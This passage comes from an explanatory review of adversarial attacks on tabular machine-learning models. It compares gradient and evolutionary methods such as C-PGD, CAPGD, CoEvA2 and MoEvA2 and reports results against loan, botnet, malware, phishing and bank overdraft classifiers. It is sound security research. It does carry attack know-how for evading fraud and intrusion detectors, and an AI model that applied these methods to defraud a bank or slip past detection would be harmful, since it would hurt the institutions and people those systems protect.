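| LCLD (loans) | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| LCLD | PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
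| LCLD | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| CTU-13 (botnets) | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |

On the botnet data, PGD fooled the network every time and the solver made every record valid, but the network then classified all the repaired records correctly. The solver looks for the nearest valid record without checking how the network classifies it, so the repair can undo the change that fooled the network. For example, if PGD has lowered only the instalment, restoring the original instalment is a simple way to satisfy the formula, but it also restores the original decision. On the loan data, the solver rarely found a valid record within the budget.

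### Adding the penalties to the loss

C-PGD, short for constrained projected gradient descent, subtracts the constraint penalties from the loss that PGD tries to increase:

loss(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

The sum covers the constraints ω in Ω. If the whole expression increases, the model is doing worse, the record is closer to being valid, or both. Simonetto and colleagues include only convex penalties, which have no false minimum where a downhill step could get stuck. A repair function handles the remaining constraints at each step.

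This gave the study's first valid adversarial examples from a gradient attack, for 9.85% of the 4,000 loan applications. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the success rate only to 10.75%, and increasing the perturbation budget beyond a distance of 0.1 made no difference.

On the botnet data, C-PGD never satisfied the constraints, no matter how many iterations it ran. The researchers attribute this to the 360 relationships, each of which adds a term to the formula. The gradients of these terms can point in different or even opposite directions.

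A single feature shows how this happens. Suppose that increasing it by one unit raises the model's loss by 0.6 and reduces the violation of one rule by 1, but increases the violations of two other rules by 1 each. The attack adds these effects together:

0.6 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.4

PGD uses only the sign of the total, so it lowers the feature by a full step. This makes the record easier to classify correctly and worsens the violation of the first rule. The next step may reverse the change if one of the other rules now holds and its penalty drops out of the sum.

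The starting example adds to the difficulty because it satisfies all the constraints. Every penalty is therefore zero at first, and the first step depends almost entirely on the loss. That step can change all 432 mutable features at once and break many constraints.

The results fit this explanation. On the loan data, the penalties barely affected the misclassification rate, which was 22.20% for PGD and 22.03% for C-PGD. On the botnet data, the penalties reduced the rate from 100% to 17.57% without producing any valid records. Simonetto and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, which they could have done by removing constraints in stages to see when the attack begins to work.

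### Better steps

Three years later, Simonetto and colleagues suspected that the weakness lay partly in how C-PGD moves. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, they introduced CAPGD, which makes four changes:

- **Adaptive steps.** C-PGD shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule. CAPGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget and halves it at certain checkpoints if progress has been poor, for instance if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
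- **Momentum.** Each move combines 75% of the newly calculated step with 25% of the previous move, so one unhelpful gradient has less influence.
- **Two starts.** The attack runs once from the starting example and once from a random point within the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid records.
- **Repair.** After every step, the attack recomputes all features that a formula defines.

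The researchers tested CAPGD on five neural architectures for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs features against each other. RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, STG learns to switch off unhelpful features, and VIME learns partly from unlabelled records. The table shows accuracy on the class an attacker would want to escape, before and after the attack. WiDS is the dataset of intensive-care records.

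| Architecture | URL | LCLD | WiDS | CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 → 10.9% | 69.5 → 27.1% | 75.5 → 48.0% | 95.3 → 95.3% |
| RLN | 94.4 → 12.6% | 68.3 → 0.2% | 77.5 → 61.8% | 97.8 → 97.8% |
| VIME | 92.5 → 56.3% | 67.0 → 2.6% | 72.3 → 51.4% | 95.1 → 95.1% |
| STG | 93.3 → 72.6% | 66.4 → 55.5% | 77.6 → 65.1% | 95.3 → 95.3% |
| TabNet | 93.4 → 19.3% | 67.4 → 6.3% | 79.7 → 10.2% | 96.1 → 96.1% |

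These results show that some gradient attacks can handle constraints. On the loan data, CAPGD cut RLN's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%, even though invalid records counted as failed attacks. In the same comparison, C-PGD did not change the accuracy of any of the five loan models. Across all models and data sets, CAPGD succeeded on every starting example where C-PGD did, and on 6,597 others where both C-PGD and a third gradient attack failed.

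However, the comparison was probably unfair to C-PGD. Both attacks had only ten iterations, whereas C-PGD had 1,000 in the 2021 study. According to the published schedule, a ten-iteration run divides C-PGD's step size by ten after every step. With a budget of 0.5, the step sizes are 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and so on, which add up to about 0.056, a ninth of the budget, while CAPGD's first step size is 1.

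The researchers also removed CAPGD's components one at a time. For RLN on the loan data, accuracy under attack rose from 0.2% to 5.3% without the repair, to 1.4% or 1.6% with only one of the two starts, and to 1.1% without the adaptive steps. These are all far below 68.3%, so no single component explains the gap. Removing the repair made a clear difference only on the loan data, where formulas define some of the features.

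None of the five botnet models lost any accuracy. This does not show that they are robust, because an evolutionary search with the same budget reduced TabNet's accuracy on this data from 96.1% to 0%. In a combined attack that runs CAPGD before the search, giving CAPGD up to 100 iterations did not improve the results on the botnet data.

### Pulling records back with a diffusion model

Another approach is to learn what real records look like and pull altered records back towards them. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, do this with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data in many small steps. Their method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few steps of PGD and a few denoising steps. After each denoising step, it also moves the record in the direction that reduces the constraint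 violation fastest:

x_new = x_denoised − γ · ∇Φ / ‖∇Φ‖

Φ is the total violation, and γ determines how far the record moves. The method uses a larger γ when the denoising and the constraints would move the record in similar directions.

Dogoulis and colleagues tested CARDIFF on the loan data, where Φ adds up the squared violations of six relationships.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Constraint violation Φ |
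|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| C-PGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF came much closer to satisfying the constraints than the other attacks and fooled the model more often than PGD. But its average violation was still 1.8, and the study does not report how many records were valid. Every record could break the rules slightly, or nine in ten could be valid and the tenth have a violation of 18. The robust accuracy figures apparently count invalid records as successful attacks, so they are not comparable with those in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*.

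CAPGD's high average violation is surprising, since its repair should keep features such as the instalment consistent. Because Φ squares each violation, a few extreme records may account for most of the average.

CARDIFF also requires constraints with usable gradients. If-then rules and fixed lists of values must first be approximated by smooth functions, which introduces errors. The method works best when the starting record is already close to real data. If it starts further away, it can get stuck at a point that still violates the constraints because no small change reduces the violation.

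### Projection and feature families

CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, enforces the constraints after the attack. It runs TabPGD, a version of PGD adapted to tabular data, then projects the result onto the mined rules, replacing it with a nearby record that satisfies them. On three data sets and two neural architectures, CaFA produced records that were both misclassified and valid more often than earlier attacks did. It changed few features, and by smaller amounts than those attacks.

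CaFA resembles the combination of PGD and Gurobi that never succeeded on LCLD or CTU-13. It may do better because TabPGD changes fewer features, which leaves less to repair, and because the mined rules contain no formulas. The rules also miss some faults, so some records that CaFA counts as valid may be impossible.

Other researchers have built domain knowledge into the attack itself. Simonetto and colleagues describe a variant of the fast gradient sign method that uses correlations between features to set how far each one moves. They also describe a Carlini-Wagner attack on network traffic that weights groups of features according to how hard they are to modify. Both attacks make the altered records more plausible, but neither ensures that a particular formula holds.

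*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) goes further by sorting the features into families that have to change together. At each iteration, the attack changes the feature with the largest gradient along with the rest of its family. If the result breaks a constraint, the attack adjusts the values until they are valid again. For example, if it adds packets on one port, it might also have to raise the number of bytes, since every packet contains some. Handling one family at a time avoids adding up hundreds of conflicting penalties.

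The checks take time. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.95 seconds per botnet example for *FENCE*, about eight times as long as PGD. The method also takes more work to set up. *FENCE* presents it as a general framework, but Simonetto and colleagues found the published code too closely tied to botnet data to reuse in other domains.

Chernikova and Oprea's success is not directly comparable with CAPGD's failure on CTU-13. Simonetto and colleagues used the botnet features that Chernikova and Oprea had created, but the two studies used different models and perturbation budgets. CAPGD attacked five specialised architectures with a budget of 0.5, while even C-PGD had a budget of 4 on a simpler network. *FENCE* may succeed where CAPGD does not because of the feature families, a larger budget or a weaker model. To find out, a tester would have to run both attacks on the same model with the same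 budget and check the results against the same constraints.

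## Searching with one weighted score: the bank overdraft study

When the standard attacks produced no valid adversarial example for the bank's overdraft model, Ghamizi and colleagues wrote CoEvA2 (Constrained Evolutionary Adversarial Attack), a genetic algorithm that scores every candidate on validity and misclassification together. For 8.45% of the 4,000 rejected requests they tried, it found a valid record that the model wrongly approved and that overdrew the account by a worthwhile amount.

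### The bank's system

The bank is BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. When a customer makes a payment larger than the account balance, the bank's payment software uses the model to decide whether to allow it. Payments the model approves go through, while a bank employee reviews those it rejects and can overrule the decision. An attacker therefore gains most by turning a rejection into an approval, because no employee then looks at the request, and the bank only checks later whether the customer has repaid. Ghamizi's doctoral thesis, *Multi-objective Robust Machine Learning For Critical Systems With Scarce Data* (2022), reports that, according to the bank, some users were already trying to trick its automated checks for fraud and money laundering.

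The bank had records of 400,000 overdraft requests from a 30-month period. It labelled each approved request by whether the customer repaid on time. For rejected requests, it had to estimate the label from the customer's later transactions. It used 275,000 requests for training and kept 125,000 for testing.

The bank wanted a model that made real-time decisions its staff could explain. After comparing single decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, it chose a random forest of 500 trees, each up to eight levels deep. Before any attack, the forest was 99% accurate on the training requests but 80% on the test requests.

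The bank gathers the forest's 46 features from about a dozen sources. Ghamizi's thesis lists 16 of them as mutable: the transaction features that the bank updates after every payment, plus nine features that identify clients and accounts or can take only a few values. The bank computes some of the other features once a day, so a payment cannot affect them before the model's decision on that payment.

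Ghamizi and colleagues attacked only test requests, because a real attacker can influence future requests but not those in the training data. They started from 4,000 examples drawn at random from the 19,274 test requests that the forest had correctly rejected.

### How CoEvA2 evolves a request

CoEvA2 runs once for each starting example. The part of a candidate that it can change, called the chromosome, is the list of 16 mutable features. Before scoring a candidate, the program adds the 30 immutable features of the starting example, so no candidate can violate immutability. Each run proceeds as follows:

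1. **Initialise.** Create 40 candidates by giving the mutable features random values. The program enforces only the constraints that involve a single feature, meaning boundaries and fixed lists of values.
2. **Score.** Calculate the fitness of each candidate, where a lower number is better.
3. **Select.** Compare candidates two at a time and discard the worse of each pair, which leaves 20.
4. **Cross over.** Combine pairs of survivors into 20 new candidates.
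5. **Mutate.** Change some features of the new candidates at random, then return to step 2.

After 10,000 generations, the program returns the members of the last population that satisfy the constraints.

For step 4, CoEvA2 uses simulated binary crossover. If two parents have the values a and b for a feature, their children have the values

c₁ = ½[(1 + s)a + (1 − s)b]

c₂ = ½[(1 − s)a + (1 + s)b]

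where s is a random number that is usually close to 1. For example, two parents with payments of 2,000 and 3,000 and an s of 1.2 produce children with payments of 1,900 and 3,100. The children's average always equals the parents' average. When the parents are similar, so are the children, which means that the search takes smaller steps as the population converges.

Two valid parents can have an invalid child. Suppose one parent has monthly repayments of 500, an income of 2,500 and a debt ratio of 0.20, while the other has 1,200, 3,000 and 0.40. A child might inherit roughly the first parent's repayments and the second parent's income and debt ratio. Its debt ratio would then be about 0.40, when it should be about 0.17.

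Step 5 uses polynomial mutation, which moves a feature by a random share of its range and makes small moves much more likely than large ones. With a common setting, half of all mutations move a feature by less than about 3% of its range. Each of the 16 features has a 1 in 16 chance of changing, so a child has one mutation on average, and about 36% of children have none.

The algorithm has no repair step, so it doesn't recompute the debt ratio when income changes. Ghamizi and colleagues deliberately allowed invalid candidates, which can survive for many generations. If the program deleted every invalid record, the search could only move between valid records that lie one random change apart, and in a tightly constrained domain there may be few of those. Keeping invalid candidates lets the search pass through them to reach other valid records, provided the fitness eventually favours validity.

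### Four objectives in one number

The fitness combines four objectives, all expressed so that lower is better:

| Objective | Measure | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| f₁: misclassification | the forest's probability for the class "reject" | 2 |
| f₂: distance | L2 distance from the starting example | 1 |
| f₃: overdraft amount | 1 divided by the amount | 100 |
| f₄: constraints | mean penalty over all constraints | 1,000 |

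CoEvA2 adds them up:

fitness(x) = 2f₁ + f₂ + 100f₃ + 1,000f₄

The overdraft amount is specific to this bank. It represents how much the attacker could gain and the bank could lose, and the researchers considered an overdraft relevant only if it exceeded 1,000 currency units. They set the weights with the bank's requirements and experience in mind, giving validity the highest priority, followed by the overdraft amount, misclassification and distance.

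Three candidates with the same distance and amount illustrate the effect of the weights:

| Candidate | Probability of "reject" | Mean penalty | 2f₁ | 1,000f₄ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Cutting the probability from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the fitness by 0.6, but a mean penalty of 0.001 raises it by 1.0. Candidate A therefore beats candidate B, even though the forest still rejects A. The weight of 1,000 thus keeps the search close to valid records.

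However, candidate C beats candidate A despite being invalid. Because f₄ is a mean, it dilutes individual violations. If there were 20 constraints and C violated one by 1% of its scale, f₄ would average that violation with 19 zeros. A larger weight on f₄ would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, since the penalty for a small enough violation is always less than the improvement in f₁. The program filters out such records at the end, but by then they may have displaced valid ones.

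Distance causes a similar problem. Ghamizi and colleagues wanted it only to rank candidates that were already valid and misclassified, but in a sum it affects the score of every candidate. If the only way to lower the probability from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 0.7 to the distance, the total gets worse, and the search will tend to discard a record that the model misclassifies.

The effect of a weight also depends on the range of the quantity it multiplies. If every feature ran from 0 to 1, two records that differ in 16 features could be at most 4 apart. When the researchers ran the search with the constraint objective alone, they measured distances from 0.2 to more than 1,000, so at least some features must have been on a larger scale. A distance of 1,000 adds as much to the fitness as a mean penalty of 1, so distance may have been one of the largest terms in the early generations, despite having the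 smallest weight.

The amount objective depends even more on scale. If the amount is in plain currency units, raising an overdraft from 1 million to 100 million lowers 100f₃ by a negligible 0.0001 or so. If it is a fraction of a 100 million maximum, the same change lowers 100f₃ from 10,000 to 100 and outweighs everything else. The study describes the objective as normalised but doesn't give the scale. The results fit the second version better, because all the successful runs reached the maximum amount.

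### Thirteen thousand examples from 338 requests

CoEvA2 succeeded for 8.45% of the 4,000 starting examples, or 338 requests. Elsewhere in the study, Ghamizi and colleagues report 341 successes, or 8.5%. They don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

In these figures, a result counts as a success only if the overdraft exceeds 1,000 currency units. Without that condition, CoEvA2 found a valid misclassified record for 17.2% of the starting examples. This is the figure to compare with success rates in other studies, which rarely include a minimum gain for the attacker.

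The successful runs produced more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, or about 38 per successful starting example. Since each population has 40 members, nearly the whole final population must have been valid and misclassified in a typical successful run. Members of a converged population tend to resemble each other, so the 13,000 examples are probably variations on a few hundred attacks.

The researchers plotted the four objectives over the successful runs. The constraint violations disappeared after about 100 generations. The overdraft reached 100 million currency units, the most the system authorises, within 200 generations and stayed there. The distance fluctuated around 0.9, and the average probability of "reject" settled near 0.35, just below the forest's threshold.

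A thief is unlikely to request 100 million on an ordinary account, and a bank would presumably notice such a request. The search reached that amount because larger amounts always improved the fitness and no constraint stopped it earlier. The bank checked many of the generated examples, but the study does not report how many or what share the bank found credible.

### Twenty-four days of computing

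Attacking all 4,000 requests took about 24 days on roughly six processor cores of the bank's server, or 8.6 minutes per request. With 40 candidates in each of 10,000 generations, the program calculated about 400,000 fitness values per request and 1.6 billion in total.

Much of this running time may be unnecessary, because Ghamizi and colleagues conclude from their plots that 200 generations can be enough for a well-chosen starting example. A run of that length would take about ten seconds, and all 4,000 runs would take half a day. A tester could search briefly from every request and continue only the promising searches, but the study does not report how many successes this would miss.

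An outside attacker could not run CoEvA2 directly against the bank. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out in their review that query limits, delays and detection systems restrict attackers, and an attacker could not submit 400,000 trial overdrafts from one account. Customers also don't see the forest's probability, which the search needs at every step. The attacker would have to be an insider or have a good copy of the model.

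Attackers would also have to know the constraints. In his thesis, Ghamizi concludes that the bank's hand-made features and rules make an attack with reasonable resources impossible until someone discloses the constraints. His evidence is that a handful of existing attacks failed, and an attacker might learn some rules from public documents or by trial and error. Still, CoEvA2 succeeded where those attacks failed, which suggests that keeping the rules confidential gives the bank some protection.

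### Removing one objective at a time

To find out which objectives matter, the researchers repeated the search on the same 4,000 requests with parts of the fitness function removed (an ablation). The table shows the share of starting examples for which each version found each kind of record.

| Objectives used | Valid | Misclassified | Both | Both, and over 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
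| All except distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| All except amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Constraints only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the distance objective slightly increased misclassification but left no valid records. Distance was therefore necessary for validity in this search, although it had the lowest weight and might seem to serve only to make the altered request less conspicuous.

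Removing the amount objective instead raised validity from 58.9% to 100%. Without it, the search made small changes to other features and barely changed the amount. No overdraft exceeded 1,000 units, which suggests that the requests it succeeded on started with small amounts. Raising the amount evidently conflicts with other constraints, since the full version found no valid record for about four in ten requests.

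Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that all four objectives are crucial. The amount objective is crucial only because they measured success partly by the amount. The version without it was slightly better at producing valid records that the forest misclassifies (18.79% against 17.2%).

Judging by the table, the researchers might also have obtained relevant overdrafts more simply, by adding "the amount is at least 1,000" as another constraint with the penalty max(0, 1,000 − amount). That penalty falls to zero at 1,000, so it would not push the search on towards 100 million and into conflict with other rules. They did not test this version. They also never removed the misclassification or constraint objective from the full fitness, because they considered both indispensable.

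### Why searching for validity alone failed

The last row of the table is puzzling because a search whose only goal was to satisfy the constraints failed all 4,000 times, even though every starting example was a real request that already satisfied them.

The cause is in step 1, where CoEvA2 leaves the starting example out of its first population. It replaces all 16 mutable features with random values, which destroys the relationships between them. After that, the search uses the original values of these features only in the distance objective, so without that objective nothing directs it back toward the valid starting example.

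The search still has the penalties, but when a penalty enforces a relationship between features, the correct value of one feature changes with the others. Suppose the starting example has an income of 2,500, repayments of 500 and a debt ratio of 0.20, and a random candidate has 6,000, 900 and 0.45. The candidate's correct ratio is 0.15. If the search lowers the ratio towards 0.15 while crossover or another constraint changes the income to 3,000, the correct ratio becomes 0.30. With many such relationships, some of them tied to immutable features, a change that repairs one can easily break another.

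The distance objective gives each feature a fixed target: 2,500 for income, 500 for repayments and 0.20 for the ratio. Moving one feature towards its target always reduces the distance, whatever the values of the other features. If all the features reach their targets, every constraint holds, because the record is then the original request. The distance objective therefore guides the search back to a region where valid records exist, and the other objectives can then guide it to a misclassified one nearby.

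Ghamizi and colleagues give a shorter version of this explanation, suggesting that limiting the distance keeps the search near the starting example, where valid records are more likely. The ablation supports this, since both versions with the distance objective produced many valid records and both without it produced none.

A more direct remedy is to start the search from copies of the original example. Simonetto and colleagues did this in their later evolutionary attack, after copies worked better than random examples in preliminary experiments. They give the same reason, that the original already satisfies the constraints and so is easier to turn into a valid altered record. The 0% figure for CoEvA2's constraint-only version therefore mainly reflects its random start. Had it started from copies, its examples would have been valid from the first generation, though its objective would not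 have rewarded any change to them.

The constraint-only search may also have had less time than the others. In one place the study gives it the same settings as CoEvA2, with 10,000 generations, but in another it counts 1,000 generations of 40 candidates. Even at the lower figure, the search tried 160 million candidates in total without success, so more time alone would probably not have helped much.

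The same search changed the forest's decision for 57.15% of the requests, more than any other version, although its fitness function did not reward misclassification. Random values within the permitted ranges are often enough to change this forest's decision.

### How far the result reaches

The 8.45% comes from one random forest at one bank, and outsiders can't check it because the data, features and constraints are confidential. Ghamizi and colleagues published their program with a substitute task based on Lending Club loans. One of its rules is that a borrower can't have more recorded bankruptcies than derogatory public records. Others can test the method on this task, but their results wouldn't be evidence about the bank's model. The researchers expect the bank's data and practices to be representative of other large banks, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other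 industries.

They ran CoEvA2 once on each of 4,000 starting requests and argue that this many independent starts are enough to rule out random effects. This is reasonable for the overall rate. If the requests are a fair sample, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, which puts the rate for this algorithm with one run per request between roughly 7.6% and 9.3%.

One run is much weaker evidence about an individual request. If a single run had a 50% chance of missing a vulnerable request's weakness, five runs would have about a 3% chance of missing it. Some of the 91.55% of requests for which the attack failed may therefore be vulnerable. The researchers acknowledge that repeated runs or more search time might improve the results, though they saw little difference when they tried larger populations and other settings in exploratory trials.

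The weights are harder to carry over to another model. A hospital or a network operator has no overdraft to maximise, and its features and penalties have different ranges, so weights of 2, 1, 100 and 1,000 would not express the same priorities. A tester would need a domain expert or many trial runs to choose new ones. Simonetto and colleagues say the main difference between CoEvA2 and their own attack is that CoEvA2 depends on case-specific objectives, tuning and expert knowledge.

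Ghamizi and colleagues also tried a grid search over possible weights and a version that keeps the objectives separate instead of adding them up. Both brought only limited improvements over the expert's weights, and the researchers thought neither was likely to make a major difference when the constraints depend so much on each other. That judgement concerns a single model, for which an expert had already chosen good weights.

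CoEvA2 also has only one weight for all the constraints, so a tester cannot make one rule stricter than another without rewriting that rule's penalty. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) introduces an attack with explicit penalty variables, which let the tester control how strictly the attack enforces the constraints and reflect their relative importance. The attack alternates between optimising the altered input and optimising the penalties. But it relies on gradients, so it could not attack the bank's forest directly.

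## Searching with separate objectives, and adding a fast first pass

CoEvA2 needs someone to set its weights for each new model. Simonetto and colleagues removed these weights in *A Unified Framework*. Their attack, MoEvA2 (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack), keeps three separate scores for each candidate. It succeeded on nearly every starting example against neural networks, but it was slow, and the same group later ran a gradient attack first to handle the easy cases.

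### Three scores for each candidate

MoEvA2 minimises three objectives:

- g₁(x) = h(x), the model's probability for the class the attacker wants to escape
- g₂(x) = ‖x − x₀‖, the distance from the starting example
- g₃(x) = the sum of the penalties over all constraints in Ω

A candidate counts as a success if g₁ is below the decision threshold t, g₂ is within the perturbation budget ε, and g₃ is zero. The search doesn't need t, because it always favors a lower probability. CoEvA2's fourth objective, the overdraft amount, is gone because it applied only to the bank. For a model with more than two classes, only g₁ changes. It becomes the probability of the correct class or, if the attacker wants a particular class, 1 minus the probability of that class.

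The algorithm compares candidates without weights by using dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first Pareto front. Setting those aside and repeating the comparison among the rest gives the second front, and so on. According to the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the advantage of this approach is that the population holds many trade-offs at once, so the user doesn't have to choose one beforehand.

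### Producing new candidates

The first population consists of identical copies of the starting example, so every candidate is valid at first.

Two-point crossover creates new candidates by cutting both parents' feature lists at the same two places and swapping the part in between. Suppose the features are, in order, loan amount, term, monthly rate, instalment and purpose. One parent borrows 10,000 over 36 months at 1%, with an instalment of 332.14, to buy a car. The other borrows 9,000 over the same term and at the same rate, with an instalment of 298.93, to repair a house. Swapping the first four features gives one child a loan of 9,000, an instalment of 298.93 and the purpose "car", which satisfies the formula. Swapping only the first two gives that child a loan of 9,000 with an instalment of 332.14, and the penalty is 33.21.

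Simonetto and colleagues chose this crossover because children keep their parents' values, which helps preserve validity. CoEvA2's crossover instead blends two numbers into new ones. The example also shows that column order matters, since two linked features are more likely to stay together if they are close in the list.

Polynomial mutation then changes some mutable features at random. It follows every rule that involves a single feature, such as staying within that feature's range, but it does not enforce relationships between features. The penalty handles those.

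That is a weakness when a rule is an equation, because a random change to the loan amount will almost never come with a matching change to the instalment. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) deal with this in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* by using the repair step from their gradient attacks in MoEvA2 as well.

The 2021 paper is inconsistent about how MoEvA2 picks parents. In the main text, it draws two candidates and takes the one that dominates, but in the appendix it picks at random. If the appendix is right, better candidates are favored only in the next step, when the algorithm chooses which candidates survive.

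### Choosing the survivors

Like R-NSGA-III, an existing multi-objective genetic algorithm, MoEvA2 pools the old population with the new candidates and fills the next generation front by front. The table gives an example with four candidates. Its last column is the weighted sum of the same scores, using CoEvA2's weights of 2 for probability, 1 for distance and 1,000 for the penalty.

| Candidate | Probability of "reject" | Distance | Penalty | Weighted sum |
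|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 400.38 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.82 |

A dominates D, because it has a lower probability, a shorter distance and the same penalty. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is closer to the starting example and B has the lower probability. C breaks a rule, but nothing dominates it, because it has the lowest probability and the shortest distance of all four. The first front is therefore A, B and C, and D falls into the second. If three candidates can survive, the search drops D, whereas the weighted sum would have dropped C.

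If the lender rejects applicants who score 0.25 or more and the budget is 0.2, B is the only valid adversarial example so far. C is still worth keeping. It might be an application that the model already scores as low-risk, with a smaller loan but the old instalment. If a later generation corrected the instalment and the result scored 0.18 for probability, 0.10 for distance and 0 for the penalty, that record would dominate both A and B. A search that had deleted C would have to reach the same record from A or B, perhaps through changes that make the scores worse first.

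Not every invalid candidate is useful in this way. Correcting the violation can restore the model's original decision, as it did when the researchers used a solver to repair the output of projected gradient descent. Each invalid candidate that survives also takes a place that a valid one could have had.

When a front has more members than there are places left, the algorithm uses reference directions, which are lines fanning out through the space of the three objectives. It assigns each candidate to the nearest line and gives places first to lines with few survivors. If only two of A, B and C could survive, C would probably be one of them, because it is far from both A and B, which have a penalty of zero and lie fairly close together.

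An unaltered copy of the starting example has zero distance and zero penalty. Every altered record has a larger distance, so none can dominate the copy, and it always belongs to the first front. MoEvA2 therefore keeps a valid record in its population unless selection by reference directions removes it.

### Networks fell more easily than forests

Simonetto and colleagues attacked 4,000 loan applications, 389 botnet records, 1,308 malicious programs and 1,129 phishing addresses. The table gives the share of starting examples whose final population contained a valid record, a misclassified record, and a record that was both. For comparison, the last column gives the success rate of C-PGD on the same networks and of the tree attack on the same forests.

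| Model and data | Valid | Misclassified | Both | Other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, loans | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% | 9.85% |
| Network, botnets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forest, loans | 99.98% | 61.84% | 41.51% | 0% |
| Forest, botnets | 100% | 7.62% | 5.41% | 0% |
| Forest, malware | 100% | 100% | 39.30% | 0% |
| Forest, phishing | 100% | 32.06% | 31.89% | 8.50% |

The first column is less impressive than it looks, because an unaltered copy of the starting example counts as valid. On the malware data, the search found a valid record and a misclassified one for every program, but for six programs in ten, no record was both. On the phishing data, almost every address with a version that the forest misclassified also had one that was both misclassified and valid, which fits that data set's looser constraints.

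The two loan models rank loans equally well. Both have an AUROC of 0.72, meaning that a randomly chosen failed loan gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repaid one 72% of the time. Yet the search succeeded against the network more than twice as often as against the forest.

This may be partly because of how dominance treats small steps. When a mutation changes a feature slightly, a network's probability usually changes slightly too, so a step in the right direction gives a candidate that nothing dominates. A forest's probability stays the same until the feature crosses a cut-off. Before that point, the child has the same probability as its parent but a greater distance, so the parent dominates it and the step is lost. The search therefore has to cross the cut-off in a single jump. Simonetto and colleagues did not test this explanation. A later experiment on loan data suggests that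 their forest results understate the danger.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of removing the weights, because it never runs CoEvA2 on these data sets and the two attacks differ in other ways, including the crossover and the first population. At the bank, Ghamizi and colleagues had found that keeping the objectives separate brought only a limited improvement. Starting from valid copies may contribute as much to MoEvA2's success as the Pareto fronts do.

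The fronts are clearly convenient, because a tester can move from loans to botnets by writing new constraints, without asking an expert how to weigh them. The 2021 paper also says that the attack needs no parameter tuning. Its experiments don't fully support this, since the researchers had to raise the number of generations from 100 to 1,000 for the botnet data after a trial run made slow progress. Three years later, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues listed among MoEvA2's drawbacks the need to tune population size, mutation rate and generations, and the amount of computation it needs.

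### Running the gradient attack first

To reduce the computation required, they developed the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). A checker first removes the inputs that the model already gets wrong. CAA then runs CAPGD, the gradient attack with adaptive steps and repair, and the checker removes the starting examples for which CAPGD found a valid adversarial example. MoEvA2 runs only on the remaining examples.

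The time saved depends on how much the first stage achieves. If CAPGD takes a seconds and breaks a share s of the examples, and MoEvA2 would take b seconds on all of them, the total should be about

a + (1 − s) · b

The 2023 version of CAA ran C-PGD, then CAPGD, then MoEvA2. On a TabTransformer trained on loan data, the two gradient attacks succeeded on 43.3% of the starting examples in about three seconds. MoEvA2 alone took 126 seconds on the full set, so the remaining 56.7% should have taken it about 71 seconds. The measured total for all three stages was 73 seconds, and the model's accuracy on the attacked class fell from 70.6% to 13.5%.

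The 2024 version dropped C-PGD after a comparison in which CAPGD broke every example that C-PGD could. C-PGD had been much stronger a year earlier. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues reported that it cut the accuracy of the RLN loan model from 68.1% to 1.9%, while CAPGD cut it only to 26.5%. In 2024, C-PGD left the same type of model at 68.3%. Both papers report ten iterations and a budget of 0.5. MoEvA2's results on this model hardly changed (0.6% and 0.8%), so the difference probably comes from the gradient attacks rather than the model. The 2023 formula scales every gradient to a length of 1 before each step, and the 2024 formula does not, which could make C-PGD's small steps even smaller. A tester who has a working C-PGD might therefore keep it as a first stage, since it takes only a second or two.

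### What each half contributes

Simonetto and colleagues tested the two-stage version on five architectures and four data sets. They pooled the results and found 477 starting examples that only CAPGD could break and 953 that only MoEvA2 could. Together, the two attacks broke all but five of the examples that a third method, best-first search, could break.

The table shows eight of the twenty combinations. Accuracy is again for the class an attacker would want to escape.

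| Model and data | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Seconds, MoEvA2 → CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, phishing | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 75 → 17 |
| RLN, loans | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 50 → 10 |
| VIME, loans | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 → 13 |
| TabTransformer, loans | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 124 → 83 |
| TabNet, intensive care | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 → 25 |
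| TabNet, botnets | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 → 182 |
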